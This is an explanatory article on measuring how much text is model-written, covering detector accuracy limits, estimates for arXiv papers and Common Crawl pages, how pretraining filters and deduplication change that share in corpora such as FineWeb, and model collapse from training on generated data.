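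1/2 + T − T²/2.

If T is 0.1, even an ideal detector will rank the pair correctly only 59.5% of the time, which is close to chance. As models imitate people more closely, single texts become impossible to classify reliably.

More text can compensate for a small difference. In Janga and Zhan's analysis, if the average difference per token between human and model scores is halved, a passage must be four times as long for the same accuracy. Chakraborty and colleagues calculated how many whole texts an optimal detector needs, given the total variation distance. Their result applies to batches of texts from one source, but the model-written share of a large mixed corpus can also be estimated when its individual texts can't be classified, as in the earlier example of a phrase that models use twice as often as people.

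Suppose a detector flags 10% of model-written texts and 5% of human ones, and models wrote 10% of a corpus. The detector would then flag 5.5% of the corpus. If its error rates are known exactly, 100,000 texts are enough to estimate the share with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. But if the false-positive rate were actually 5.5%, a corpus written entirely by people would have the same flag rate. As model and human text become harder to tell apart, mistakes in the assumed error rates become the main obstacle, and a larger corpus doesn't reduce them.

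### An application to arXiv papers

In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science. It cited a rise in model-written submissions but gave no figures. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimated the model-written share of papers that arXiv had posted. They sampled about 124,000 papers from 2020 to 2025 in four disciplines and used a language model to separate reviews, surveys and position papers from the rest. They then applied both Pangram and the word-frequency method of Liang and colleagues to the abstracts. They ran Pangram on 100 papers a month in each discipline.

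Pangram flagged none of the computer-science papers from 2020–2022 that served as the control. The word-frequency method gave a false share of 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for the others, probably because people writing reviews have always favoured some of the words that chatbots use. Elazar and Antoniak therefore applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to each group separately. They assumed that the method misses no model-written papers, which reduces the formula to (r − f)/(1 − f), where r is the measured share and f is the false share in the control.

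| Computer-science abstracts | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, word frequencies, corrected | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Other papers, word frequencies, corrected | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Reviews, Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers, Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Undoing the correction gives word-frequency estimates of about 38% and 20% for 2025. Without separate control figures, the gap between reviews and other papers would have been 17 percentage points instead of 9. The correction assumes that the false shares stayed at their 2020–2022 levels. It also assumes perfect sensitivity, so the corrected figures are too low if the method misses any model-written abstracts. Missed abstracts would also make the uncorrected Pangram figures too low. If Pangram caught 80% of model-written abstracts, its 2025 figure for reviews would rise from 43% to 54%.

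A paper with a model-written abstract may still have a human-written body. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, and it flagged 58% of them. Adjusting for this lowers the 2025 shares to 26% for reviews and 16% for other papers. These figures leave out papers with a human-written abstract and a model-written body, because the researchers checked only papers with flagged abstracts.

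Both methods support arXiv's belief that models write a larger share of reviews than of other papers. But arXiv receives far more of the other papers, and by the Pangram estimate these included nearly six times as many model-written papers in 2025 as the reviews did. Moderators' workload depends more on the number of model-written papers than on their share.

### Words and ideas

All these estimates concern who wrote the words. The IdeaLens detector instead looks for the source of the ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues trained it on paraphrased outlines of about a million web documents, using labels from Pangram. For comparison, they trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents with the same labels.

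When language models wrote documents from human plans, IdeaLens flagged 95% of the documents if the plan gave only a topic, but 7% if it was a full outline. ProseLens still flagged 87% of the documents written from full outlines. When a model wrote the plans, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% at every level of detail, so longer prompts alone don't explain the drop it showed with human plans.

Computer-science students and faculty wrote fifty stories from outlines of model-generated stories. They wrote in person, which made secret chatbot use unlikely. ProseLens flagged none of the fifty, while IdeaLens flagged about two thirds. Some general-purpose models have since done better than IdeaLens. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 detected a model's ideas in 98% of such human-written texts.

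The Rogan–Gladen correction can't turn a share of model-written prose into a share of model-generated ideas, because the false-positive rate would not be fixed. For an analyst interested in ideas, a false positive is a flagged document whose ideas came from a person. Pangram will flag almost none of the documents with human ideas if people write them all themselves, but about 92% if people give full outlines to a chatbot. The rate therefore depends on how people divide the work with chatbots, and analysts can't measure it on text from before 2022.

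Even a perfect detector of ideas could not show whether a writer had examined a model's argument before using it. Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, imagines two researchers who end up with exactly the same text. One accepted a model's argument without examining it, while the other developed and tested the argument in a long exchange with the model. A reader could distinguish the two cases only from a record of how the researchers worked.

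## How much of the crawled web is model-written?

Published estimates of the model-written share of the web run from 7% to 50%. Much of the spread comes from what each team counted, since some measured every page in a crawl and others only new pages or whole websites. Two teams ran the same free detector on English pages that Common Crawl had collected one month apart, in July and August 2026. One reported that 10% were model-written and the other 33%, a difference that is harder to explain.

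### A sample of five million pages

The most thorough estimate comes from Visokay and colleagues, who covered all languages and corrected for detector errors. They drew 20,000 domains from each of 71 Common Crawl archives, dated January 2019 to August 2026, and then randomly sampled pages within each domain, for a total of 5.1 million pages from 506,000 domains.

A simple random sample would contain few pages from the best-connected sites, so the researchers sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank and sampled the higher tiers more heavily. They included all of the roughly 900 domains in the top tier, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive.

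They ran the open EditLens model on every page, and Binoculars on every page that contained English. Each page belongs to a cell defined by its language, length, PageRank tier and top-level domain (.com, .gov and so on). For each cell and crawl, the model-written share a follows the equation

log(a/(1 − a)) = baseline + language + length + tier + domain type + trend over time.

The trend is a smooth curve common to all cells, plus a steady change that differs by language, tier and domain type. Since the cells have these terms in common, the researchers can estimate a share even for a cell with few pages.

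A latent-class model links each cell's share to the flags and assumes the two detectors make independent errors. Unlike the standard version, it uses outside information about the error rates. The false-positive rates come mainly from the 30 control crawls and vary by page type. Sensitivity comes from labelled benchmarks, with one value for English and one for other languages. The researchers also let each error rate shift once after 2021, because newer models may be harder to detect and human writing may have changed.

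The last step is *poststratification*, which weights each cell by its number of eligible pages in the crawl. Without this weighting, the top tier would count far too much, because it supplied about 19% of the English-only pages sampled from the control crawls but holds only about 4% of eligible pages.

### Where the model-written pages are

In August 2026, models had written or edited text on an estimated 23.6% of eligible pages (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These rates imply a share of about 2% in early 2023 and 11% at the start of 2025.

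The 2% is probably mostly error, since the estimate was already about 1.9% in December 2021. An error of that size is small next to 23.6%, but it matters more for groups with lower estimates. The estimate for .gov pages was 1.8% in December 2021 and 5.8% in August 2026, so error may account for nearly a third of the later figure.

The table gives the August 2026 estimates for several groups. The last column shows what each share would be if every group had the same mix of the other characteristics.

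| Pages | Estimated share | With the same mix |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% | 32.5% |
| English and another language | 20.2% | 21.4% |
| No English | 17.0% | 16.8% |
| .com | 29.5% | 26.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| Most connected tier | 11.6% | 11.1% |
| Least connected tier | 27.5% | 26.7% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% | 29.4% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% | 15.7% |

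The differences hardly shrink in the last column, so they aren't a side effect of, say, .com having more English pages. The adjusted figures for .edu and .gov are less certain, because those domains lack many of the combinations the adjustment requires. The contrast by length is also doubtful, because Visokay and colleagues assume that the detectors catch short and long model-written texts equally often, whereas detectors usually miss more of the short ones.

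The two least connected tiers consist of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. They hold 70.5% of eligible pages and account for about 79% of the increase since 2021. Almost all of their contribution came from a higher share of model-written pages within these tiers rather than from growth in the tiers themselves.

The model-written share of English-only pages rose by 10.8 percentage points a year after January 2025, compared with 4.8 points for pages without English. Visokay and colleagues consider it well established that the share is growing faster in English, but uncertain how much faster.

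### New pages and whole websites

People wrote many of the pages in a crawl long before chatbots, so new pages should have a higher model-written share. Dolezal and colleagues estimated this share from 33 monthly samples of pages new to the Internet Archive, the last from May 2025. They kept English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words and ran that paragraph through Pangram 3, a commercial detector. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of these pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

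They didn't correct this figure for errors. Pangram 3 had made no errors in their tests on texts of more than 50 words, but those tests used only 20 human and 20 model-written texts for each range of lengths. A detector that misses 10% of model-written texts would still get 20 out of 20 right about one time in eight. The sampling method also gives less weight to heavily archived domains, which would raise the share if the pattern by tier that Visokay and colleagues found holds for new pages too.

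Articles have the highest model-written share of any population measured so far. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026 by the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl that have a publication date and at least 100 words. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks). Primarily AI-generated articles made up 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. The share was 49.6% in early 2025 and 49.9% in early 2026.

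Each detector wrongly flagged less than 2% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT. Each also missed, on average, less than 2% of the articles that the researchers generated with three recent models. Correcting for these errors would change the 2026 figure by only about 0.3 points. But the researchers didn't test the detectors on model drafts that people had edited, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles now have mixed authorship.

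The model-written share of articles levelled off, but surprisingly, the share of all pages grew faster. If site owners replace a fixed fraction of the web's pages each year, the overall share grows in proportion to the gap between the model-written shares of new and existing pages. Using Graphite's figures for new pages, that gap averaged roughly 30 percentage points before January 2025 and 33 afterwards, so the growth rate should have risen by little more than a tenth. Visokay and colleagues found that it nearly doubled. Product and service pages may have caught up with articles, owners may be rewriting old pages with chatbots, or detectors may be wrongly flagging more human text than they used to.

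*DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) classifies whole websites. It counts a site as dominated by machine-generated text if models wrote most or all of its prose. The method runs the Binoculars detector on 15 English pages from a site, each with at least 200 tokens of main text. A simple classifier then labels the site from the spread of the 15 scores, so no single page has to be clear-cut. In tests, it mislabelled 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of model-written ones. It almost never flagged sites where a model had only polished human text.

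They applied it to 117,069 sites archived between 2020 and July 2026, and found that 7.3% were model-dominated. The share rose from 2.0% of sites first archived in the second half of 2022 to 25.0% of those first archived in the first half of 2025. It then fell to 20.9% for early 2026, probably because Binoculars misses text from the newest models. After the site builder Wix changed its system in September 2026, the researchers made 67 sites with it, and the method caught none of them. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. With a commercial Pangram detector in place of Binoculars, the method caught all 67 Wix sites, but classifying 100,000 sites that way would cost over $100,000 instead of about $300.

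Money helps explain the growth. Of the model-dominated sites, 79.6% had a clear financial motive, compared with 59.9% of the others, and many belonged to plumbers, clinics and other service businesses. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and held more than 290,000 posts on subjects such as recipes and home life. When He and colleagues compared pages from before and after ChatGPT on 34,172 older sites, scores had shifted clearly towards model-written text on 14% of them, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Many of the sites that shifted mix human and model-written pages, so the 7.3% figure doesn't include them.

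Model-written pages also seem to resemble one another. Dolezal and colleagues found that flagged pages had 33% higher average similarity in meaning than unflagged ones and were much more positive in tone. They found no significant link between the monthly model-written share and factual errors or uniformity of style. The evidence on errors is thin because it rests on 50 fact-checkers and a correlation across 33 months.

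The table sets these studies beside Pew Research Center's, which measured every English page in a crawl, whatever its age.

| Study | Population | Text judged | What counts as model-written | Error correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | Main text | Any substantial model writing or editing; EditLens and Binoculars | False positives and misses | 24%; English only, 33% |
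| Pew Research Center | All English pages, July 2026 | All text on the page | EditLens score of at least 0.2 | None | 10%; dated pages from after ChatGPT, 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive, mid-2025 | Longest paragraph, at least 100 words | Pangram 3 verdict of AI-generated or AI-assisted | None | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles with a date, early 2026 | Article of at least 100 words | Mostly AI; average of three detectors | None | 50% |
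| He and colleagues | English sites first archived in early 2025 | Main text of 15 pages | Most of the site's prose; Binoculars | None | 25%; all sites since 2020, 7% |

### Why the same detector gives 10% and 33%

Page age explains why Graphite's figure is higher than Pew's, but not why Pew's and Visokay's differ. Pew and Visokay both cover old and new pages, and both used the version of EditLens built on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open language model. The one-month difference between them accounts for about one percentage point at the current rate of growth.

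Correcting for detector errors explains almost none of the gap. Visokay and colleagues' published fit implies that EditLens caught about 93% of model-written English pages after 2021. With that sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 4.5%, it would flag about a third of English-only pages before correction, so the corrections for misses and false positives nearly cancel. Correcting Pew's 10% figure with the same sensitivity and Pew's false-positive rate of about 1% gives 9.8%. Even a sensitivity of 72%, the benchmark average, would raise Pew's figure only to 12.7%.

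Weighting can't explain the difference between the two studies either. Both aim to count every page equally. Even if the whole web had the same share of model-written pages as its most connected tier, that share would be 11.6%. This figure includes pages in languages other than English, where the share is lower than in English.

A difference in minimum page length probably explains most of the gap between Visokay and colleagues' 33% and Pew's 10%. Visokay and colleagues leave out pages with less than 500 characters of main text, and Pew describes no such rule. About 58% of all captures meet that minimum. If the same were true of English pages, and none of the shorter ones were model-written, the model-written share of all English pages would be 19%. The fraction of English pages that meet the minimum may be smaller than 58%. In He and colleagues' sample, only 32% of pages tagged as English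 had 200 tokens or more of English main text, though that is a stricter rule. If 40% of English pages met the 500-character minimum, the model-written share would be 13%. Visokay and colleagues estimate that EditLens would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% lies below it.

**The definition of an English page** may account for some of the rest. Visokay and colleagues' 33% excludes pages that also contain another language. Including all of those pages would lower the figure to about 28%. Pew's sample may include some of them.

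**The text and the threshold** also differ between the two studies, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. Pew gave the detector all the text on the page, including menus and footers, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text first. A long menu written by a person could lower the score of a model-written article. Pangram, the company that makes EditLens, trained this version on passages of at most 1,024 tokens. If the input is cut off at that length, a long menu could also push part of the article past the limit. Dolezal and colleagues found that wrapping a model-written text in web-page code had no effect on Pangram 3, but they didn't test it with human-written menus.

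Pew chose a threshold of 0.2 because it gave results close to those of the commercial detector Pangram 3.3. The two detectors agreed on 96% of 62,370 pages, but their similar totals are weak evidence that either is right, because Pew had tuned one to match the other. Visokay and colleagues instead chose a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written benchmark texts.

Flag rates from before ChatGPT help narrow this down. EditLens flagged 4.5% of Visokay and colleagues' English-only control pages, or about 3.2% after weighting the tiers by page count. If 40% to 58% of English pages pass the length rule and EditLens never flags the rest, it would flag 1.3% to 1.9% of all English pages. Pew found about 1%. The remaining gap is proportionally about as large as the 2026 gap between 13–19% and 10%. Whole-page input or a stricter threshold at Pew could explain both gaps. Finding out which would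 require running both kinds of input at both thresholds on the same pages.

The age of the pages raises another doubt. Pew's 35% for dated pages from after ChatGPT is only slightly above Visokay and colleagues' 33% for English pages of every age. If 35% were right for all new pages, 94% of eligible English pages would have to be newer than ChatGPT to reach 33% overall. With Graphite's 50%, the share would be two thirds. Neither study reports how old the eligible pages are.

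For now, it seems reasonable to estimate that models wrote 10% to 19% of all English pages in the crawl, and about a third of those with a substantial amount of text. The second figure is more relevant to training because developers usually discard pages with little text, though their other filters also change the share.

### How far to trust the correction

Visokay and colleagues' interval of 22.9% to 24.4% accounts for sampling error and uncertainty in the error rates, but it assumes that their statistical model is correct. To test that assumption, they refitted the model in 16 other ways. The estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% in every version that let the error rates shift after 2021 and the share change over time. It was 27.7% when the error rates could not shift, but that version fitted the data much worse.

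All these versions allow the error rates to shift at most once. After 2021, a rise in flags can come from more model-written text or more false positives, and the flags alone aren't enough to tell which. In a pilot with a smaller sample, the researchers let the error rates change gradually from crawl to crawl. The estimate for the end of the period then fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much change they allowed, and the fit was about equally good. They therefore describe the final level as conditional on a single shift. Running a newer detector on recent pages known to be human-written would test that assumption, but such pages are hard to find.

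The sensitivity estimates are weak because they come from benchmarks, and nobody has a labelled sample of model-written web pages. For EditLens on English text, the fitted sensitivity is about 93%, well above the benchmark average of 72%. If the true sensitivity were 72%, the same flags would imply that about 43% of English-only pages are model-written. The fitted shifts in sensitivity after 2021 were also three to six times as large as the researchers had expected, which suggests that the benchmarks represent web pages poorly.

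EditLens may be even less sensitive to text from the newest models. Its training data came from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. When Pangram released version 3.3 of its commercial detector, it acknowledged that the previous version had misclassified some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. The open EditLens model has a similar design, and if it has the same problem, the 2026 estimates are too low.

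Binoculars, included as a source of independent evidence, adds little. In the control-period fit, its sensitivity was 4.6%, about the same as its false-positive rate, so it did barely better than chance. The fitted shift raises its sensitivity to about 18% after 2021, still far below the 36% to 73% it achieved on benchmarks. Of the pages that EditLens flagged in the latest crawls, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13%. In tests by He and colleagues, text from several 2026 models got scores typical of human writing, which may explain why Binoculars flagged so few. The estimate of 24% therefore depends almost entirely on EditLens.

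EditLens does badly on pages that mix English with another language. It flagged 28.5% of them in the control crawls, more than the 20.2% now estimated to be model-written. At that rate, more than half of its current flags on these pages would be false. If the true false-positive rate were five points higher than assumed, the estimate for these pages would fall by about six points. They make up a quarter of all eligible pages, so the overall estimate would fall by about 1.5 points, the full width of the published interval.

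The estimate for pages without English is even less reliable. Pangram's *Model Card for editlens_Llama-3.2-3B* lists English as the detector's only language. More than half of these pages are in languages missing from all the validation data, and Binoculars didn't score them. The estimate ranged from 13.3% to 22.3%, depending on how much the error rates could shift.

Most of these figures also depend on detectors from one company, Pangram. Visokay and colleagues, Pew, and Dolezal and colleagues based their main estimates on them, and Graphite included one in its average. A blind spot common to these detectors would affect all four studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

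Pangram also gave two of the studies free use of its commercial detector. Visokay and colleagues say the company did not direct their research decisions or review their material before release. Dolezal and colleagues say it had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish, and that they applied for the grant only after testing several detectors and choosing Pangram's. Graphite thanks all three detector companies for access.

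Other evidence supports the rise, though not its exact size. Graphite found similar trends with GPTZero, Copyleaks and Pangram, and He and colleagues found a steep increase up to 2025 using Binoculars alone. Pew also counted stylistic features directly on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes became about twice as frequent, and constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y" became nearly three times as frequent. The frequency of a set of words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled by early 2024 but has hardly changed since. That could mean the model-written share of new pages has levelled off, as Graphite found for articles, or that newer models use those words less.

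## How much of it reaches pretraining corpora, and what does it do there?

Developers discard most of a crawl before training, which can raise or lower the share of model-written text. FineWeb's filtering is the easiest to follow because its developer, Hugging Face, documented the steps in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) and trained small models to test them.

### From crawl to corpus

The first step extracts the main text from each archived page and drops menus and footers, so pages with little main text contribute almost nothing. For a 2026 crawl, this would raise the model-written share, which is higher among pages with substantial text. A language filter then keeps only pages that a classifier scores as English, which raises the share again because model-written text is more common in English.

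After these steps and some basic quality rules, the 96 crawls that Hugging Face used in 2024 still held about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates cut this to 20 trillion, and further rules cut it to 15 trillion.

How a developer removes duplicates has a large effect on the share. Hugging Face first removed duplicates across all the crawls, starting from the newest and deleting from each older crawl any text that had already appeared. This removed more than 90% of the text in the oldest crawls and left only 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained without deduplication. The company therefore removed duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that stays online for years can enter the corpus many times.

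Suppose 100 human-written pages stay online through ten crawls, and 100 new pages, half of them model-written, appear only in the tenth. Removing duplicates within each crawl, as FineWeb does, leaves 1,100 documents, of which 50, or 4.5%, are model-written. Removing duplicates across all crawls leaves 200 documents, of which 50, or 25%, are model-written. FineWeb's method therefore lowers the model-written share by keeping repeated copies of older pages.

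Corpora also include older crawls, which dilute the model-written share further. C4, which developers still use, comes from a single crawl in 2019 and contains practically no chatbot text. FineWeb has grown from 15 trillion to more than 18.5 trillion tokens since 2024 by adding newer crawls, up to June 2025, so roughly a fifth of it dates from after spring 2024. The trend that Visokay and colleagues found for English-only pages implies a model-written share of about 16% in January 2025. If that share holds for the newer fifth, model-written text from those crawls makes up about 3% of the whole corpus, and crawls from 2023 and early 2024 add a little more. This rough estimate treats a share of pages as a share of tokens and assumes that FineWeb's filters keep human and model-written text at the same rate.

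*Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) shows how much a share of documents can differ from a share of tokens in PDF files, which have become a major source of training text. Common Crawl cuts off files above a size limit, and this affected 23% of the PDFs but 63% of their tokens. Ordinary web pages vary less in length, but the estimated model-written share was higher for longer pages, so models may have written a larger share of the tokens than of the pages.

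### Do quality filters remove model-written text?

Simple filters that look for signs of a broken or empty page, such as repeated lines or very few lines ending in punctuation, remove crude machine-made text fairly well. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied Nepenthes, a program that site owners use to trap AI crawlers in a maze of nonsense pages. It generates the pages with a Markov chain, which picks each word only from words that followed the previous ones in some source text. A reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages. Two of the crawls used for the released corpus had captured 36 such pages, and the researchers found one among the more than 443 million documents released from those crawls. The language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985.

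Chatbots write complete sentences with normal punctuation, so their text should mostly pass these rules. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 35 language models to generate comments on YouTube videos. They report that the comments remained usable after the kind of filtering developers apply to pretraining data, but were less diverse than human comments.

Many developers also train a classifier to recognise "high-quality" text, often using a model's judgments of quality as the standard. For FineWeb-Edu, a more selective version of FineWeb, Hugging Face had Llama 3 70B score about half a million documents from 0 to 5 for educational value. Hugging Face then trained a small classifier to imitate those scores and kept only documents that the classifier scored 3 or higher. This removed 92% of FineWeb, and models trained on the remaining text did better on tests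 of knowledge and reasoning.

The FineWeb-Edu filter responds to style as well as content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles. This would reverse the filter's decision on about 7% of them and admit text it had rejected. A site owner who asks a chatbot for a well-organised article may unintentionally get the same help passing the filter.

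Some filters are trained on model-written examples. One classifier in *GneissWeb* (2025), another project to select good pretraining data, was trained with 200,000 positive examples, of which 190,000 were textbooks, stories and blog posts written by the model Mixtral. The negative examples were web documents that another Mixtral model had given low scores. A classifier can separate these two sets largely by learning how Mixtral writes, and it would then keep documents partly because they read like model-written text. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a similar choice in DCLM, a widely used testbed for building corpora, whose filter treated model-generated instruction data as positive examples and web text as negative.

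A filter that keeps model-written documents at a moderately higher rate than human-written ones can considerably increase their share of the corpus. Suppose models wrote 10% of a crawl, and a filter keeps 16% of the model-written documents and 7.1% of the human-written ones. The filter keeps 8% of documents overall, as FineWeb-Edu's does, and the model-written share doubles to 20%. Apart from FineWeb-Edu's 8%, these figures are invented, and the evidence that real filters keep model-written text at a higher rate is indirect. A direct test would run a good detector on both the kept and the discarded documents from one recent crawl.

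Developers may come to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filtering matters less as the computing power used in training grows. But the documents in its tests date from before 2023 and probably contain little model-written text, so the result may not hold for newer crawls.

### Measuring the share in FineWeb

Hugging Face made an early check for chatbot text in 2024. It had trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each of the 96 crawls and found that some crawls produced much better models than others, with strong results from the most recent ones. To see whether chatbot text might explain the recent results, it counted seven expressions that ChatGPT often used, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply.

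Hugging Face concluded only that the added text did not seem to do drastic harm, and warned that this might not hold for much larger training runs. That caution was justified, because the crawls differ in many other ways and Visokay and colleagues estimate from the overall trend that models wrote only about 7% of pages in early 2024. With so little model-written text, an effect on a small model would have to be large to be detectable.

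WildAI is a more direct audit. Russell, Glickenhaus and colleagues created it for *How Much Is an AI Token Worth?* (2026), which studies how model-written web text affects scaling laws. Rajendhran and colleagues, who used part of WildAI to train their detector of ideas, report that it labels FineWeb documents by format, topic and authorship, using Pangram 3.3.2 for authorship. FineWeb is a released corpus, so the labels describe text that has already been extracted, filtered and deduplicated. The share of model-written documents by crawl year would show whether FineWeb has followed the web as a whole.

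Pangram labelled about 56% of the FineWeb documents that Rajendhran and colleagues used as AI-generated, but this is not a reliable estimate of FineWeb's overall share because the sample was selective. They chose a million English documents of at least 500 words in eight long-form formats, such as opinion pieces and creative writing, and discarded those that Pangram labelled as mixed. Five of the WildAI study's seven authors also co-wrote the technical report for Pangram 4, so it would be valuable to check the labels with an unrelated detector.

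In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) propose a way to screen a whole corpus without labelling its documents. They measure how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly word sequences become rare, and how much the text's predictability differs between three small language models. A model-written corpus should have a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare sequences and smaller differences between the models. They combine the measurements into a single distance from a reference sample of older human text, adjusting for each measurement's normal variation and the correlations between them.

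The evidence for the combined score is very thin. In the main test, Myakala and colleagues built 36 corpora of only 20 documents each, using eight ordinary sentences and six repetitive templates they had written by hand. The score ranked these corpora by their share of template text with a correlation of 0.930, but vocabulary alone did better, at 0.969. A second test did use text from language models, the largest with 135 million parameters, but compared just 12 human and 12 generated documents for each model. They did not compare the score with any existing detector.

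They acknowledge most of these limits and report a useful finding about calibration. When they set the alarm threshold using the same 15 documents that defined "normal", it flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples instead of the intended 5%. When they used a separate set of 100 documents, the rate was close to 5% in every field.

Even on better data, SynthSentry would not estimate the share of model-written text, because it gives a distance and has no way to convert that into a percentage. The distance also has no direction, so a corpus with an unusually rich vocabulary could score as high as one with an unusually poor vocabulary. A new mix of subjects could raise the score even if the corpus contained no model-written text. Such drift also affects positive-unlabeled estimators.

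### Corpora that developers keep closed

Nobody outside the leading companies can run a detector on their training data, but some of the products they release contain traces of it. One is the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase et al., 2024) showed how to use a tokenizer to recover the proportions of different kinds of text in the data it was trained on.

Most tokenizers start with single characters and repeatedly merge the pair of neighbouring units that is most frequent in some training text. The order of the merges therefore limits what that text can have contained. Suppose "th" occurs 30 times per 1,000 characters in English prose and 4 times in computer code, while a double space occurs 2 times in prose and 40 times in code. If c is the share of code and the tokenizer merged the double space first, then

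2(1 − c) + 40c ≥ 30(1 − c) + 4c,

so code made up at least 44% of the text. Each further merge adds inequalities of the same kind, and thousands of them together can leave only a narrow range of possible mixtures. Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60% of the text behind GPT-3.5's was code.

Hayase and colleagues did not apply the method to authorship, where it would have two problems. Letter pairs are about equally frequent in human and model-written English, so most merges would be compatible with almost any share of model-written text. Whole words that chatbots favour would be more informative, but they enter the merge list late. The tokenizer may also be older than the corpus. For example, they found that Llama 3's tokenizer extends GPT-3.5's, which predates most chatbot text.

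A model's output also provides evidence about its training corpus. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* trained classifiers to recognise which of several public corpora, such as C4 and FineWeb, a passage came from. The classifiers also worked on passages generated by models trained on those corpora, so differences in filtering leave traces in a model's output. In principle, these traces could help identify the sources of a closed corpus. Estimating the model-written share of a corpus this way would be much harder, because all the output is model-written and later training changes its style.

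Developers' own statements are sometimes more informative. Hugging Face quotes Meta as saying that it used Llama 2 to help build the quality filters for Llama 3, and Microsoft as saying that Phi-3's training data included text generated by language models. A company that uses recent Common Crawl archives without screening for authorship will also take in unlabelled model-written text, but outsiders can't tell how much weight it gives to those archives.

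### How repeated training can lose rare text

The best-known fear about model-written training data is *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied chains of models in which each learned from the output of the one before. Small errors build up from one generation to the next, and rare text disappears first.

For example, suppose human writing covers 100 unusual subjects, each with a probability of one in 1,000, and a corpus contains 1,000 documents. A model learns the frequencies in the corpus perfectly and generates a new corpus of 1,000 documents, and the next model learns from that new corpus.

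Each of the 100 unusual subjects has a 37% probability of being left out of the first corpus by chance. Once a subject is missing, it can never return, because no later model has seen it. About 73 of the subjects are gone by the fifth corpus, and about 84 by the tenth. The 16 or so that survive are about six times as common as they were in the original text. By contrast, a subject that made up 30% of the original text will typically still be within five percentage points of that share.

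In this example, each model's only mistake is to copy its sample exactly. Real models make other errors too, because they can't represent every pattern in the text and their training is imperfect. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, replaced the text with the model's output, and repeated the process. Performance declined over the generations, but only slightly when they kept 10% of the original text in each one.

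*A Tale of Tails* connects this loss to scaling laws. If models never write about certain rare facts, no amount of model-written text will teach a new model those facts, so the benefit of extra data runs out sooner.

### Replacing old text or adding to it

Human-written text remains on the web when new models come out. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared two ways of training successive generations of models, either replacing the earlier data with model-written text or adding that text to it. Language models trained on children's stories got worse when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but not when the stories accumulated. The paper also proves that, for linear regression, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data are replaced, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error if they accumulate.

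By contrast, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) proves, also for a form of regression, that a fixed share of synthetic data as small as 1% can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Larger models can make the problem worse.

The two results rest on different assumptions, as another example shows. Suppose human sentences average 20 words, with a standard deviation of 10, and each model learns this average from examples. Every generation brings 10,000 new sentences. The first model learns only from human sentences, so its estimate has a standard error of 0.1 words. In one case, later models reproduce what they learned without bias. In the other, each model writes sentences that average one word longer than those it learned from.

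| Data for each new model | Standard error after 10 generations | After 100 | Bias after 10 generations | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's text | 0.32 words | 1.00 | 9 words | 99 |
| All text so far, human and model-written | 0.12 | 0.13 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 30% from the previous model, 70% new human text | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The two left-hand columns of figures apply to models without a bias, and agree with Gerstgrasser and colleagues. In the second row, models have written 99% of the text by the hundredth generation, but the standard error has risen only from 0.10 to 0.13, because the old human sentences remain and each new batch changes the average less than the one before. If the models' errors are random, a very high share of model-written text can therefore do almost no damage.

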